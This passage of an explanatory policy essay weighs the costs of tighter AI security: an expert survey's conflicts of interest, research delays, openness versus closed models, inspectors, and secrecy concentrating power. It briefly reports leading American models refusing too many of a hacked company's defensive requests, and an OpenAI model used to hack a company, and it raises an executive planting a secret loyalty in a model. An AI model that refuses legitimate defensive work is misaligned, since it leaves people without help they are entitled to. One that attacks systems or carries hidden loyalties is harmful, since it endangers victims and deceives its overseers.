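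Some of the people who ran the survey had a commercial interest in the results. Irregular employs three of the authors and helped design the interviews and the workshop. It sells red-teaming, the subject of the second most cost-effective project. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring agents. The paper discloses this, and RAND had reviewers with no financial interest check whether the method or the recommendations favoured these companies. The workshop participants, not the companies, rated importance. Still, whoever designs a survey can influence which projects people consider.

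A more basic problem with using the list to rank dangers is that the experts ranked remedies. A terrible danger may rank low if nobody has a promising idea for preventing it, and a smaller one may rank high because its remedy is cheap. The public collection of tools ranked first for cost-effectiveness, but its importance score was 8.75, less than a fifth of the deterrence strategy's score.

Many remedies also address several dangers. The deterrence strategy is meant to prevent both theft and sabotage, so a vote for it doesn't show which the voter feared more. Sharing information could help with every kind of failure. The survey is therefore better evidence about what to do next than about which dangers are most serious, and Gekker and colleagues don't claim that it ranks them.

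### What tighter security costs

More security can slow down research, although every answer so far assumes that it is good. People who work in isolated rooms can't search the internet freely or ask a colleague on another team for help. Barnett and Scher list as an open question how much such rules have slowed secret government projects.

A simple calculation with invented figures shows when the delay might be worthwhile. If a measure slows a developer by 10%, the developer loses about 1.2 months of progress a year. If a theft would save the nearest rival six months, the measure has to lower the yearly chance of such a theft by at least 20 percentage points to protect the developer's lead. Some measures wouldn't lower it that much. But the calculation leaves out theft by terrorists and criminals, who aren't competing to develop AI, and the delay is no loss to someone who thinks AI is advancing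 too fast. A company can also avoid much of the delay by letting researchers use a model without giving them the file.

Controls on who may use a model have different drawbacks from protection against theft. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators write that a Chinese AI developer's share price roughly doubled after the administration suspended Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. They also write that a company hacked by an OpenAI model used a Chinese model to investigate, because the leading American models refused too many of its requests. The senators fear that customers who can't rely on American models will choose foreign ones that have security problems. The second example shows that safeguards against attackers can also hinder defenders, but two examples don't prove a general trend, and the share price may have risen for other reasons.

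Security can also reduce outside scrutiny. The public learned about most of the break-ins of 2026 because companies chose to disclose them or victims complained. Ten members of the House of Representatives criticised this reliance on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Stricter secrecy would make it easier for a company to withhold such incidents and justify doing so as a security measure.

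Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, takes the argument for openness further, saying that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*. Anyone can inspect an open-weight model, and defenders can adapt it without asking its developer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it is hard to apply guardrails to such models or monitor how people use them, as Shepard and Eastland report. Both men have a commercial stake, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Huang's argument applies to weak models, which researchers can study at little risk, and Amodei's applies to models that can help build a biological weapon, since publishing one could do irreparable harm.

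Governments may also need to see what their rivals are doing. If a government knows its rival is years from a breakthrough, it has less reason to rush testing. Barnett and Scher therefore ask whether some kinds of security are harmful because they hide projects from other countries.

The usual answer to both worries is to protect secrets from theft but let chosen inspectors see them. An inspector could examine training records or question a model in a guarded room, without taking a copy away. This works only if the inspectors are independent and can report what they find. Each inspector is also another person a spy could bribe, so a company that wants real scrutiny has to accept a slightly higher risk of theft.

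The most serious drawback of secrecy is that it can leave power with fewer people. If only a handful of employees are allowed to see the most capable model, they know things about it that the rest of the company, the public and perhaps the government don't. That makes the model harder to steal, but it also makes it easier for an executive to plant a secret loyalty in it. Barnett and Scher have a similar worry about a guarded national project. Compared with a future in which government interferes little, they think such a project would lower the risk of misuse from high to low, but raise the risks of war and of permanent authoritarian rule from medium to high. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of security, because the national project also races for military superiority.

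Requiring several people to approve each important step could reduce this danger, especially if they work for different organisations. For instance, a developer, a regulator and an outside auditor could each hold one of the keys needed to start a training run or release a model. This would make theft and coups harder, because the culprit would have to deceive or recruit more people. It would also slow urgent repairs, and it would fail if all three answered to the same leader. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of lasting authoritarian rule as medium even in the future they prefer, which includes an international halt, because someone would still have to control the world's most powerful chips.
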